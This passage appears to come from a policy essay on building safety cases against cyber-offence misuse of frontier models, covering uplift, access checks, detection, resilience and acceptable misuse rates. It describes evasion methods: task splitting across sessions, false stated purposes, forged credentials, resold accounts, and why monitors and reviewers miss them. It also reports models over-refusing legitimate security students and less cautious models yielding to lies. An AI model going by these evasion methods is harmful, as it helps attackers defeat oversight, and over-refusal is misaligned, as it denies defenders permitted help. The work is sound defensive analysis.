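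It would have lasted about three months. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the Critical threshold.

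The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zero Energy may also be less secure than the targets that Irregular called fully hardened. These limits are reasons to doubt that the models could break into every well-defended company. But an inability argument requires evidence that they can't, and 23 successes in 23 completed runs is strong evidence in the other direction.

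AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. That was the right condition for testing inability, which Goemans and colleagues define as what a system can't do even without safeguards. The developer of a model like this has to make some kind of control case.

The test results also make the one-month rule hard to defend for cyber offence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and Constantin reports that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. But the example safety case counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover threats that happen quickly.

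Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for fields where even the best models fall well short. But a control case for frontier cyber offence has to include arguments that still work when the requests look innocent. There are at least five such arguments, and none requires a system to infer the user's intent from a message.

### No meaningful uplift

A developer arguing that attackers could do nearly as well without its model needs to compare it with the tools attackers would otherwise use, including other companies' models. One source of evidence is a human uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a difficult task with the model and others without it. The trial should give participants mostly ordinary-looking work and record time and cost as well as success.

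Time and cost matter because AI can increase harm without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. The agency said the tools gave them "no new capability", but that AI had increased their speed, scale and persistence and lowered their costs.

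A developer would be wrong to quote the phrase about no new capability as evidence of no uplift. In the worked example, suppose AI leaves the chance of success at 2% but makes attempts so cheap that their number doubles to 100 a year. Expected harm then rises from $20 million to $40 million. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues would leave out this increase because it uses a fixed number of attempts per year.

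The argument also has a loophole when several companies sell similar models. Each can truthfully say attackers would get the same help from a rival, and so report no uplift, even if the models together have greatly increased the harm. A developer that includes rivals' models in its baseline should therefore also report the uplift compared with no AI.

### Restricted access

Trusted access keeps out attackers who can't pass the developer's checks, however believable their prompts are. In the worked example, attackers who are kept out work at the same pace as people without AI. If the checks keep out nine in ten attackers, uplift falls from $35.6 million to about $3.6 million.

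To support such a figure, the developer needs to know how often impostors get through. It can pay testers to apply with false credentials, and it can track how often people steal, share or sell accounts. Shah and colleagues suggest asking users to state their intended use and then checking whether their requests match it over time, much as universities review protocols for dual-use research.

The calculation assumes that the attackers who get past the access checks are typical, which they probably aren't. A well-funded group is better both at obtaining a real company's credentials and at using the model's output. If the one attacker in ten who gets through accounts for half the expected uplift, the checks have halved the uplift instead of cutting it by 90%. The NCSC also named illegal resellers of model access as one driver of the recent attacks, and Anthropic's biology cases included a customer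 of an unauthorised reseller. A safety case that relies on access checks therefore has to include people who use someone else's account.

Access checks also can't stop a verified professional who turns to crime, so the developer has to watch what verified users do as well.

### Detection before harm

The argument here is that the developer will recognise a harmful project from the series of requests and cut the attacker off before serious harm occurs.

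Detection can help even when it is delayed. Suppose that, in the worked example where four in five requests pass as ordinary, the developer detects every attacker on day 30 and bans them permanently. The attackers keep what they have learned but work without AI for the remaining 70 days. Uplift falls by 70%, to about $10.7 million. A ban on day 90 would reduce uplift by only a tenth.

The most important evidence is therefore how long detection takes compared with how long the attacker needs. A detection rate alone can mislead, because it may include attackers the developer caught after they had finished. In GTG-1002, Anthropic's monitoring found the attackers, but the company also confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

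A safety case that relies on detecting misuse should specify which harm the detection is supposed to come before. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an AI agent working on a task split into separate requests often does some harm, such as accessing login credentials, several steps before the request that completes the task. A monitor that raises the alarm just before the final step prevents the worst harm but not the theft of the credentials.

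The monitor also needs to look across conversations. *Magnet* (2026) tested harmful projects submitted in a single prompt, over several turns, or over several sessions. As the researchers spread the same requests out, refusals made up a smaller share of the failed attempts. Splitting raised the success rate for only some models, but the researchers consider that enough reason to monitor the person or organisation behind the sessions.

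When a biological project takes months, analysts may have time to review the account and ask the user for an explanation. A network attack of the kind AISI tested could finish before a reviewer's next shift. For cyber offence, the argument therefore holds only if automated systems can interrupt the activity within minutes or hours, and these systems will sometimes interrupt honest testers.

A developer could estimate what share of attackers it detects by hiring teams to carry out realistic but harmless projects, without telling the people who run the monitoring, and recording how far each team gets.

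### Societal resilience

Some defences work whatever tool the attacker uses. Software companies can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and health agencies can look for signs of a new pathogen in wastewater. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists such resilience as an alternative to relying on safeguards. In the uplift model, resilience lowers either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage a successful attack does.

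How much credit the developer can take depends on what would have happened without its model. Suppose better patching halves every attacker's chance of success in the worked example. If the patching would have happened anyway, expected harm halves both with and without the assistant, and uplift falls from $35.6 million to $17.8 million. If the patching happened only because of the assistant, expected harm is $27.8 million with the assistant and remains $20 million without it, so uplift falls to $7.8 million. The second calculation favors the developer, so the developer should have to show that its model, and not some other, produced the fixes.

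Recent evidence on cyber resilience is mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. But it also reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. For instance, a faulty automated fix can bring down a working system, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm.

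*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He also warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Three weeks later his agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks and said none of the weaknesses involved was new.

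This suggests that the number of patches issued is poor evidence of resilience. A patch protects only organisations that install it, and attackers seem to be finding many that haven't fixed old problems. A developer would do better to measure how quickly organisations install fixes and how often attacks on them succeed, and to repeat these measurements as models improve. After the AISI result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all of them.

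### Net benefit

A developer can also concede that its model adds to harm but argue that it does more good. The developer considers honest and dishonest users together, as Anthropic does when it imagines 1,000 people sending the same message, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing any one user's intent.

The evidence must measure benefits the same way as uplift, leaving out whatever would have happened without the model. Suppose defenders use a model to prevent $500 million of damage, but could have prevented $450 million with an older one. The model's benefit is then $50 million, which exceeds an uplift of $35.6 million by $14.4 million. Counting the full $500 million as the benefit would put the difference at $464.4 million.

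The argument can fail even when the arithmetic is right. A release restricted to verified defenders might keep $45 million of the benefit and cut the uplift to $3.6 million, which would make the open release the worse choice. The people who gain may also not be the people who lose, and making a bank safer does not help a hospital whose systems go down.

A developer can also count benefits twice. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their safety case because whoever sets the threshold for acceptable risk should already have accounted for them. If the threshold allows for the model's benefits, a developer that exceeds it can't cite the same benefits as an excuse. Net benefit is better used to justify the threshold, or the choice between two ways of releasing a model, than to support a claim that harm is low.

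### Putting the case back together

The top claim of the example safety case can stay the same, but its support has to change. Refusal tests can still measure how the assistant handles requests it is meant to refuse, but the developer should also estimate the attacker's progress over the whole project, including the parts that look ordinary. Access checks, detection and resilience then have to reduce the resulting uplift.

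Multiplying the effects of checks and bans is valid only if the attackers who pass the checks are as easy to detect as the rest. In the worked example, checks that keep out nine in ten attackers and bans on day 30 would together reduce uplift from $35.6 million to about $1.1 million if this condition held. But a group patient enough to set up a convincing front company is probably patient enough to keep its account looking normal. The developer should test monitoring on accounts that have already passed the checks, and use that result in the calculation.

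A developer that doesn't know what share of attackers' requests pass as ordinary can assume the worst case, in which they all do. Refusals then don't reduce uplift, which starts at $80 million. The same checks and bans would reduce it to $2.4 million, again assuming that the attackers who get in are typical. If the threshold is $5 million, the safety case holds whatever the share is. With a threshold of $2 million, the case fails under the worst-case assumption, and the developer has to find out the actual share.

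## Measuring misuse that looks like ordinary use

Refusal tests are the usual measure of a model's resistance to misuse, but they can't measure what share of an attacker's requests pass as ordinary work. In a refusal test, the developer sends the model requests that somebody has already judged harmful and counts how many it refuses. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberDualEval* that tests of cyber misuse typically use openly malicious requests, such as requests for malware. An impostor's request for a penetration test doesn't fit in such a set because only its purpose is harmful. A tester who saw the text alone would mark a refusal as a mistake.

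Tests of dangerous knowledge show how much a model knows, but not whether its safeguards would slow an attacker down. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. The questions were close to misuse but not harmful in themselves.

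### Matched requests

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. A model counts as safe on a set only if its answers to all three main versions are safe.

Scoring whole sets exposes failures that an average hides. Suppose two models each answer 300 prompts, grouped into 100 sets of three, and each gives 30 unsafe answers. Both are safe on 90% of prompts. But if the first model's unsafe answers all fall in ten sets and the second's are spread over 30, the first is safe on 90 sets and the second on only 70.

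This design measures how a model responds to the user's stated purpose. A liar would state the benign purpose, so a model with a perfect score would fully help the liar. Testing whether a model respects real authority requires changing something other than what the user says.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell authorised office tasks from unauthorised ones, using 135 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. The memo comes from a verified colleague in one version and from an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes the pair only if it acts in the first case and holds back in the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. When the researchers hid the verified information, the two versions were identical, and ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average, only through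 random variation in their answers. With the information visible, they passed 49%. Most of the remaining failures were authorised tasks that the models didn't complete, so blocking every unauthorised action would have raised the score only to 63%.

### How models treat a claimed purpose

Saebo and colleagues directly tested the effect of claimed purpose, using known flaws in real software and in hacking puzzles. They asked models to explain a flaw, demonstrate it or build a working attack. They classed explanations as safe and attacks as risky, and had security experts grade each demonstration by how much work it would leave an attacker. In one experiment, they added four statements about the user's context to 50 tasks and ran them on five models.

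Three of the models changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without any stated context, but only 20.8% to 50.6% with one, depending on the statement. This made it easier to misuse, because a user can easily lie about the context. Claude Opus 5.5 instead became more cautious, which made it less useful to honest people. It helped with 53.4% of safe requests without a stated context and 37.0% to 50.7% with one.

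A small change isn't always a good sign, because a false story makes little difference when a model would have helped anyway. One of the three steady models was from DeepSeek, and Saebo and colleagues found that the open-weight models they tested rarely refused anything.

An earlier study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student mentioned being authorised, or something similar, and 11.6% of the rest. That comparison is weak on its own, because students may have been more likely to mention permission when asking for something sensitive. When the researchers removed the claims and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance,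 because they reworded prompts that a model had refused, and a model sometimes answers on a second attempt what it refused on the first.

The three models in that study date from 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. But both studies suggest that a developer can't assume a claim of authority will help the person who makes it. The developer has to test each model with and without the claim, on both safe and risky requests.

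### False credentials

A credential test needs three versions of each request: one with a genuine credential, one with a false credential and one with no credential. The difference in help between the false version and the one with no credential measures how much the lie gains. The difference in help between the genuine and false versions measures how much the developer's checking achieves. If the forgery is perfect and the system sees only text, this second difference is zero.

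In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that approve or deny routine requests such as refunds and insurance claims. They wrote 130 requests that clearly fail the rules because one piece of evidence is missing, then had the customer supply a made-up fact or a forged supervisor approval. The instructions labelled everything the customer wrote as unverified. GPT-6.1 Sol approved none of the requests with a forged approval, while Seed-2.0-Mini, a small model, approved 42.1% when it reasoned before answering and 3.6% when it didn't.

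Moving the same false claim to a different point in the conversation changed the approval rate by as much as 43 percentage points. A developer that tests a false credential at only one point could badly underestimate how often it works. Refund requests are also simpler to judge than requests for penetration tests, because written rules determine whether a refund is due.

Testers should score the help a model gives, not what it says about the user's identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes tests in which a user claims, without evidence, to be the assistant's developer. Some assistants made up a quiz to verify the user, but passing it didn't change what the user could get.

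### Whole projects and planted accounts

Tests of single requests miss task splitting, so Brown and colleagues tested larger goals. They compared an attacker's success rate using a strong model with safeguards to the success rate using only a weak model without them. The difference is meaningful only if the questions are too hard for the weak model, answerable by a strong one, and refused when asked directly. About 4,800 candidates yielded only 50 usable biology questions.

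The researchers found that splitting a task recovered much of the help that models refused when asked directly, especially for the models that refused most. Split requests were also harder to recognise one at a time than jailbreaks were. They conclude that a monitor needs to consider an account's history. But their biology test used multiple-choice questions, so success meant picking the right answer rather than completing a project. A test for a safety case should also include the dull parts of a project, which a set of refused questions leaves out by design.

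A developer can test its monitoring by hiring teams to run harmless projects from planted accounts. The owners of the targeted systems must first agree to take part, and senior staff must approve the exercise. Besides these impostors, the developer needs testers who do the same work with genuine permission.

The test needs honest accounts as well as planted impostors, because without them a monitor that flagged everyone would look perfect. It also needs enough accounts to give a precise estimate. If monitors catch 30 of 50 impostors, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

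### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests with false credentials and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In 10 million comparable requests, that could mean 30,000 failures. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

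GPT-6.1 Sol had a clean record in the refund study's 130 tests of the forged approval, but by the same arithmetic, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%. Yao and colleagues also used GPT-6.1 Sol to help select the requests, which may have favoured it.

The calculation requires independent tests. If the 1,000 tests are 50 false stories, each reworded 20 times, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run 50 tests, and the upper limit is 5.8%. The requirement that tests be "comparable" is equally demanding, because real attackers drop stories that fail and reuse ones that work.

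### What developers have counted

Tests can show how often a lie would work, but developers need data from real use to find out how many people are lying. Anthropic has published more of this data than most companies, although none of its figures is a rate of misuse.

The most detailed set covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the accounts' activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

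The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because the company had enough detail about their activity. They don't report how many accounts were active in the same period, so we can't calculate a rate. Even with that number, we could calculate only the rate of well-documented bans, and the accounts that looked most like ordinary customers would be the most likely to be missing. The rise in risk also depends on which accounts were detected and documented, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. The dataset also doesn't distinguish models that were deceived from models that failed.

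In September 2026 Anthropic described a second count. It had reviewed 30 days of use that it linked to institutions of adversarial states, and counted about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had clear dual-use potential. This isn't a misuse rate either, because Anthropic selected the activity by who was behind it. The 35 are research efforts, not users or requests, and Anthropic doesn't give the total amount of research on its service or say how many of the 35 worried it. Dividing the worrying ones by 35 would give the share of dual-use work among these institutions' projects, which isn't a measure of misuse.

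Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The bans could be for breaking any of Anthropic's policies, including the rules on which countries it serves. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans. The overturned bans are 0.12% of the total, but this is not the false positive rate, because most banned users never appealed and a false positive rate is a share of all legitimate accounts, not of banned ones.

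### How many flags are correct

A developer could instead start from everything its classifiers flag. But when misuse is rare, most flags are wrong even if the classifiers are good.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. In a million requests, 100 are malicious and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

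Published detectors don't come close to that. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as it works. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments when set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. If both rates applied to single requests in the example above, about one flag in 540 would be correct. But the researchers chose challenging benign sessions, so the monitor would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic.

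Detectors often have a higher false positive rate in real use than in testing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports tests of jailbreak detectors that their developers had set to a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts. On real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that rate. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate requests instead of 1%, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

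The share of a detector's flags that are correct also changes from one population to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), an average of 95.5% of a detector's flags were correct in two datasets where most items were positive, but 18.3% were correct in a third, where about one item in ten was positive. If a model card reports this share without saying how common misuse was in the test set, readers can't work out what the share will be in real use.

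A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the 10,089 flagged requests. It would keep 81 of the 90 malicious ones and about 100 legitimate ones, so 45% of the final flags would be correct. But if the first check flags an honest penetration tester's request, the second probably will too, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

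### From flags to prevalence

A developer can estimate how common misuse is without knowing which flags are correct. Let π be the share of accounts that are malicious, *s* the detection rate and *φ* the false positive rate. The share of accounts flagged, *f*, is then

f = πs + (1 − π)φ

and rearranging gives

π = (f − φ) / (s − φ)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction from 1978. Suppose a developer flags 0.5% of accounts and its false positive rate is 0.3%. If it detects 60% of malicious accounts, the true share is 0.2/59.7, or about 0.34%. If it detects only 20%, the true share is 0.2/19.7, or about 1.0%. In a service with 10 million accounts, the same 50,000 flagged accounts could correspond to about 34,000 malicious accounts or about 102,000.

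The false positive rate matters just as much, as these estimates for the same 0.5% of flagged accounts show:

| False positive rate | Malicious share at 60% detection | Malicious share at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.67% | 2.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.34% | 1.0% |
| 0.4% | 0.17% | 0.51% |

If the false positive rate were 0.5%, the estimate would be zero, since honest users could account for every flag. A developer should therefore publish a range. *AuAu* (2026) uses the same correction in a study of political bias in models. It repeatedly resamples both the main data and the data used to measure the classifier's errors, so its final range reflects the uncertainty in both.

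A low number of flags doesn't show that misuse is rare if the detector misses most of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of error that transaction agents made. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and the researchers conclude that a result of zero couldn't put any limit on the true rate without independent human review.

The formula divides by zero when impostors lie perfectly, because *s* then equals *φ*. No number of flags is enough to estimate how many such impostors there are. A related problem is that the detection rate from planted accounts measures how often the testers' lies are caught. If real impostors lie better than the testers, the true share of malicious accounts is higher than the estimate.

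### Who decides what counts as misuse

All these rates depend on someone labelling requests or accounts as malicious or legitimate. The labels are most reliable when the purpose is obvious, which is when they are least needed. In *OpenSafeIntent*, human reviewers judged every malicious prompt they checked to be validly malicious, but the purpose was written into the prompt. In *CyberDualEval*, three security experts rated how far a correct answer would take an attacker. Pairs of ratings matched exactly 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether the answer was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Judging intent, which the experts didn't have to do, is harder. Anthropic says it can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work.

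Leaving out difficult cases makes a detector look better than it is. Alfano and colleagues used an AI judge to label their sessions and left segments unlabeled when its reasoning didn't reach a clear conclusion. That is sensible for training, but it means the 93.1% detection rate excludes these segments, and a convincing false story is likely to produce many of them.

An impostor's story can also fool the reviewer. Suppose 100 impostors use a service, and 40 of them tell stories that fool both the classifier and the person who checks its work. The classifier catches 54 of the other 60. Because the reviewer has labelled the 40 as honest users, the developer reports a detection rate of 90% (54 of 60), when the true rate is 54%. AI reviewers have the same weakness, as the approvals of forged credentials in the refund study show. More reviewers reading the same transcript won't help much, because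 they all see the same story.

Better labels come from outside the conversation. The developer knows the status of the accounts it planted, and the owner of a network can say whether it agreed to a test. Victims' reports also help, though they mostly cover successful attacks that the victims noticed. The developer can also randomly sample accounts, including unflagged ones, and try to confirm the claims those users made. That costs money and intrudes on honest users' privacy, so the sample will be small.

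Some accounts will stay unresolved, and the developer should report them separately. If reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, find five malicious and can't classify another 20, the malicious share of the sample is between 0.5% and 2.5%. Reporting only the lower figure would count every unresolved account as honest.

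## Setting an acceptable residual misuse rate

A developer that knew exactly what share of its users were malicious would still have to decide whether that share was too high. The same rate of misuse can lead to trivial or enormous harm, depending on how many people use the service and what malicious users can do with its answers.

### From a rate to expected harm

The harm a developer should expect in a year is the product of five factors:

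expected harm = requests × malicious share × share answered × added chance of harm × size of harm

The added chance of harm is how much one answer raises the probability that a malicious user succeeds. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a year and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, for a total of 10,000. If the safeguards let 10% of those through, the model answers 1,000. If each answer adds a 0.1% chance of a harm that costs $1 million, the service causes one extra harm a year on average, for an expected annual cost of $1 million.

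If use grows tenfold from one year to the next and nothing else changes, expected harm grows from $1 million to $10 million. A model card would show the same share of malicious requests in both years, and the same share of those requests answered. A rate therefore works as a limit only if the developer also states the volume of use and the kind of harm it has in mind.

Multiplying averages can understate the harm, because the users who get past the safeguards may also be the ones who can do most with the answers. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 malicious requests come from experts, who get an answer half the time, and each answer raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. The other 9,900 come from amateurs, who get an answer 9.6% of the time, and each answer raises their chance by 0.05 percentage points. Across all requests, the share answered is still 10% and the average added chance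 is still about 0.1%. But the experts alone cause 2.5 harms a year, and the total harm is about $3 million instead of the $1 million calculated from the averages.

The developer can count its requests, but it has to estimate the other four factors. If its overall estimate is $1 million and each of those four could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $12,000 to $81 million. The errors probably won't all be in the same direction, but publishing "$1 million" without a range would still overstate how much the developer knows.

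### When to block a request

The developer controls one of the factors directly, the share answered. Let *q* be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the developer knows about it. Let *B* be the value lost by blocking an honest user, and *H* the expected harm of helping a malicious one, which is the added chance of harm times its size. As in the earlier comparison for 1,000 senders of the same message, blocking is the better choice when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

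qH > (1 − q)B

which rearranges to

q > B / (B + H)

If *B* is $5 and *H* is $500, the developer should block requests that are more than about 1% likely to be malicious. If *H* is $50,000, the cut-off falls to about 0.01%. In the service above, *H* is 0.1% of $1 million, or $1,000, and the cut-off is about 0.5%.

These cut-offs are low. At 0.5%, the developer blocks even some requests that are more than 99% likely to be honest. But the average request to this service has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, so the developer should still answer nearly everything. To reach the 0.5% cut-off, a request needs some feature about 500 times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. If impostors copy honest requests perfectly, the text contains no such feature, and the rule treats both groups the same.

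The right value of *B* varies between users. For somebody defending a hospital's network, it might be $5,000. With an *H* of $50,000, the cut-off would be about 9% instead of 0.01%. A developer that can't tell the hospital from a hobbyist has to use an average value of *B*, which will make the cut-off too strict for the hospital.

With a fallback to a weaker model, *B* and *H* become differences between the two models. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth $4 to an honest user and the stronger model's is worth $5. *B* is then only $1. If the weaker model gives a malicious user almost no help, *H* stays at about $1,000 and the cut-off falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, so the developer can act on weaker suspicion. But if the weaker model would help the malicious user just as much, *H* is zero and the fallback prevents no harm.

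### Where averages mislead

Suppose each answer to a malicious user also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. That raises *H* from $1,000 to $11,000, lowers the cut-off to about 0.05%, and raises expected harm from $1 million to $11 million a year. But with 1,000 such answers a year, the catastrophe happens on average once in 10,000 years. The developer's records will therefore almost certainly show harm of about $1 million a year, which will look like good evidence that the $11 million estimate was too high.

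Testing can't rule out a one-in-ten-million chance either, since nobody can run the tens of millions of realistic trials needed. Most of the expected-harm estimate then depends on a guess. The developer should report the part that depends on the guess separately, with a range, so that readers can see how much of the total it makes up.

Expected harm counts one loss of $1 billion the same as a thousand losses of $1 million. Victims can often recover the smaller losses through insurance or the courts. A single loss of $100 billion could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims with nothing, and no payment reverses a death. This is a reason to limit both expected harm and the probability of very large harms.

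### Ways to set the limit

The simplest limit is a fixed ceiling on expected harm, like the threshold that Clymer and colleagues take as given in their example safety case. As use grows, the developer has to cut the harm per request to stay under it. But if the ceiling applies to each company separately, whether a given amount of harm is allowed depends on how the market is divided. With a ceiling of $500,000 a year, the service above is over the limit. Ten companies that each handled a tenth of its requests would each cause $100,000 of expected harm and comply, although the total would be the same.

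British safety regulators use a more flexible rule, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published numbers for it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as generally unacceptable. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must take any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE also proposed that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

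The limits on individual risk suit a factory better than an AI service. In a country of 60 million people, misuse that killed 60 of them a year would give the average resident a 1 in a million risk of death, at the edge of what HSE finds broadly acceptable. Few people would accept 60 killings a year from one product just because the risk to each resident was that low. HSE's limit for disasters suits AI better. If the catastrophe in the example would kill more than 50 people, its probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is within that limit. But three such developers would together create a risk of about 1 in 3,300 a year, which exceeds it, so someone has to add up the risks across companies.

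Cost-benefit analysis weighs harm and benefit equally, without ALARP's bias towards precaution. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, apply it to what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones. They propose multiplying two ratios:

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
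- The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, times its average effect on a misuse it catches divided by its average effect on a legitimate use it catches.

The Targetedness Ratio here follows the paper's equation, because the inverse given in the paper's text doesn't work. The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a measure does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

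In the earlier penetration-test example, ten of the 10,000 people asking for help are impostors who each do 300 units of harm, and the rest each gain 1 unit. The Value Ratio is 3,000/9,990, or about 0.3. Refusing everyone blocks both groups equally, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1, the product is about 0.3, and refusal does more harm than good. Asking for proof of the owner's consent stops 80% of the impostors and about 5% of the honest users, which makes the Targetedness Ratio about 16 and the product about 4.8.

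A classifier can be worthwhile overall even if one of its settings does more harm than good. Suppose a classifier prevents 2,400 units of harm and causes honest users 600 units of loss, a ratio of 4. If its strictest setting accounts for 400 units of the harm prevented and 500 units of the loss, the developer should relax that setting.

Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions on what a model can do are often blunt, because later measures can draw on more facts, such as how somebody used the output. They think such restrictions are justified when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and the restriction can be precisely targeted. Their example is a model that predicts toxins, since the damage is hard to limit once somebody has made a chemical weapon.

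A developer can also set its limit by comparison with other tools. In Fable 5, for example, Anthropic aims to block searches for software vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't find them. This spares honest users from blocks that attackers could avoid by switching models, but the limit loosens whenever a competitor releases something more capable or less guarded. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a provision in OpenAI's safety framework under which the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer reserved that right, the least careful one could set the limit for all.

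Payment companies have long tolerated some fraud. EU rules from 2018 (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) let a payment provider skip the usual two-step identity check on an online card payment of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%. The limit is 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and 0.01% for those of up to €500. A provider that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption. Because the permitted rate falls as payments get larger, the rule keeps the expected loss on any exempt payment to 15 cents or less.

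AI developers could copy this design by tolerating fewer errors where the possible harm is greater, and by deciding in advance what to do when they exceed the limit, but they shouldn't copy the numbers. Cardholders usually notice a theft and report it, so the fraud rate is measurable, and a bank can return the money. Banks also bear much of the loss. Anderljung and Hazell mention the American rule that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. When an AI developer tolerates misuse, most of the loss falls on people outside the company.

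These methods can lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose the service with $1 million of expected harm could add a safeguard that halves the harm but costs honest users $2 million a year in lost help. The table's assumptions are invented.

| Method | Assumption | Should the developer add the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | The ceiling is $800,000 a year | Yes, unless it can get under the ceiling more cheaply |
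| ALARP | A cost is grossly disproportionate above ten times the harm removed | Yes, because the cost is four times the harm removed |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Harm and benefit count equally | No, because it loses $2 million to save $500,000 |
| Comparison with other tools | Rival models would cause 90% of the harm anyway | No, because it would really save only $50,000 |
| Fraud-style rate | At most 1 request in 10,000 may be malicious and answered | No, because the actual rate is 1 in a million |

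A developer should commit to a method for setting an acceptable misuse rate before it sees the numbers, because afterwards it can nearly always find a method that permits what it already wanted to do. Cost-benefit analysis is a sensible default for ordinary theft and fraud, where losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to compensate. For catastrophes, it is safer to cap the probability, because a small error in a guessed probability can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

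### OpenAI's thresholds

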